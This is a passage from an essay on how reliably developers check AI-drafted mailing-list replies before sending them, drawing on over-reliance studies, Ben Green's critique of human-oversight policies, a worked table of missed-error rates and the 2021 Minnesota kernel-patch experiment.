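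People don't always rely too heavily on AI suggestions. *Human 2.0?* describes a randomised trial in which an AI system suggested wording to people who were replying to others in distress. Their replies became more empathetic, and the researchers saw no sign of over-reliance. These volunteers were writing to someone they wanted to help, one message at a time. Hohenstein and colleagues, by contrast, excluded six of their 219 pairs because those participants had mostly clicked on smart replies without having a real conversation. Paid participants have less at stake than a developer whose name goes into a permanent archive, so developers would probably be more careful, at least with the first few drafts of the day.

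People also become less attentive as they check more texts. In the news experiment, Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30. The exact point means little, given the problems with that paper's numbers, but a maintainer who opens forty drafts in one sitting will probably read the last less closely than the first.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions, for instance in courts or welfare offices. Drawing on research of this kind, Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies make things worse by lending respectability to faulty systems and letting institutions avoid responsibility for them. He proposes requiring agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate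 for the task, and that the proposed oversight works, before they rely on either.

Unlike most people dealing with a welfare office, recipients on a mailing list are experts who can challenge what they are sent, so a reviewer may catch an error that the sender misses. Green's argument still applies to the claim that a human check makes disclosure unnecessary. A project that accepts this claim relies on a check whose quality it has never measured, and the reviewers who catch the remaining errors do the sender's work without knowing it.

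### What a missed error rate adds up to

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the check. Suppose a developer approves 40 drafts a week, 10% of the drafts contain an error, and the developer catches 70% of the faulty ones. The number of wrong messages sent is

drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 40 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 1.2 a week,

or about 62 a year. The other figures stay the same in this table, and only the catch rate changes.

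| Faulty drafts caught | Wrong messages a week | Wrong messages a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 21 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 62 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 104 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 146 |

Each ten-point rise in the catch rate prevents about 21 wrong messages a year. Raising the rate from 70% to 90% removes two-thirds of the errors, while a fall from 70% to 50% adds 42. The developer would find it hard to notice such a fall, because at 70% they correct nearly three drafts a week and feel diligent, and 97% of what they send is right.

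Suppose the same developer used to write 15 replies a week by hand and got 5% of them wrong, which comes to 39 wrong messages a year. Only 3% of the machine-drafted replies are wrong, but there are so many more of them that they put 23 more errors into the archive each year. A better model could reverse this: if only 2% of drafts contained an error, the total would fall to about 29 a year, even if the developer caught just 30% of the errors. Those that remained might be harder to spot, and readers would expect them less.

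No experiment has measured how often developers catch errors in drafts of technical email before approving them, so the 70% is only a placeholder. The experiments with doctors and consultants suggest that experts miss many errors. Unlike them, a developer who wrote the code under discussion can run a test or look up the line, but this helps only if the developer takes the time to do it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. They followed its wrong advice less often when the system forced them to think, for example by making them choose before they saw the suggestion. They also liked these designs least. A developer can do the same by writing a one-line answer to the reviewer before opening the draft. If the two disagree, something needs checking. If the developer can't write the line, they don't know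 the answer themselves and aren't ready to approve the draft.

### Experiments on a real list

None of the studies above took place on a development mailing list. One well-known experiment did, but it involved patches and no LLM. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities* (Wu and Lu, 2021) describes how researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities in 2020 to send the kernel's maintainers patches they knew were flawed, to see whether reviewers would notice. When maintainers found out, Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that the kernel project would reject contributions from the university, and developers spent weeks re-examining its earlier patches. Researchers who secretly sent machine-drafted replies to busy maintainers could expect a similar response.

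On a mailing list whose members had agreed to take part, developers who already use models could add a sentence about how they wrote their reply to a randomly chosen share of their replies. Researchers could then compare how soon reviewers answered, how many follow-up questions they asked and how many errors they found. Reviewers would know that an unlabelled reply might also be AI-drafted, which would change their behaviour somewhat. It would be easier to measure how well senders check their own drafts, because a mail program could add known errors to private drafts, count how many the developer caught and remove the rest before the reply was sent.
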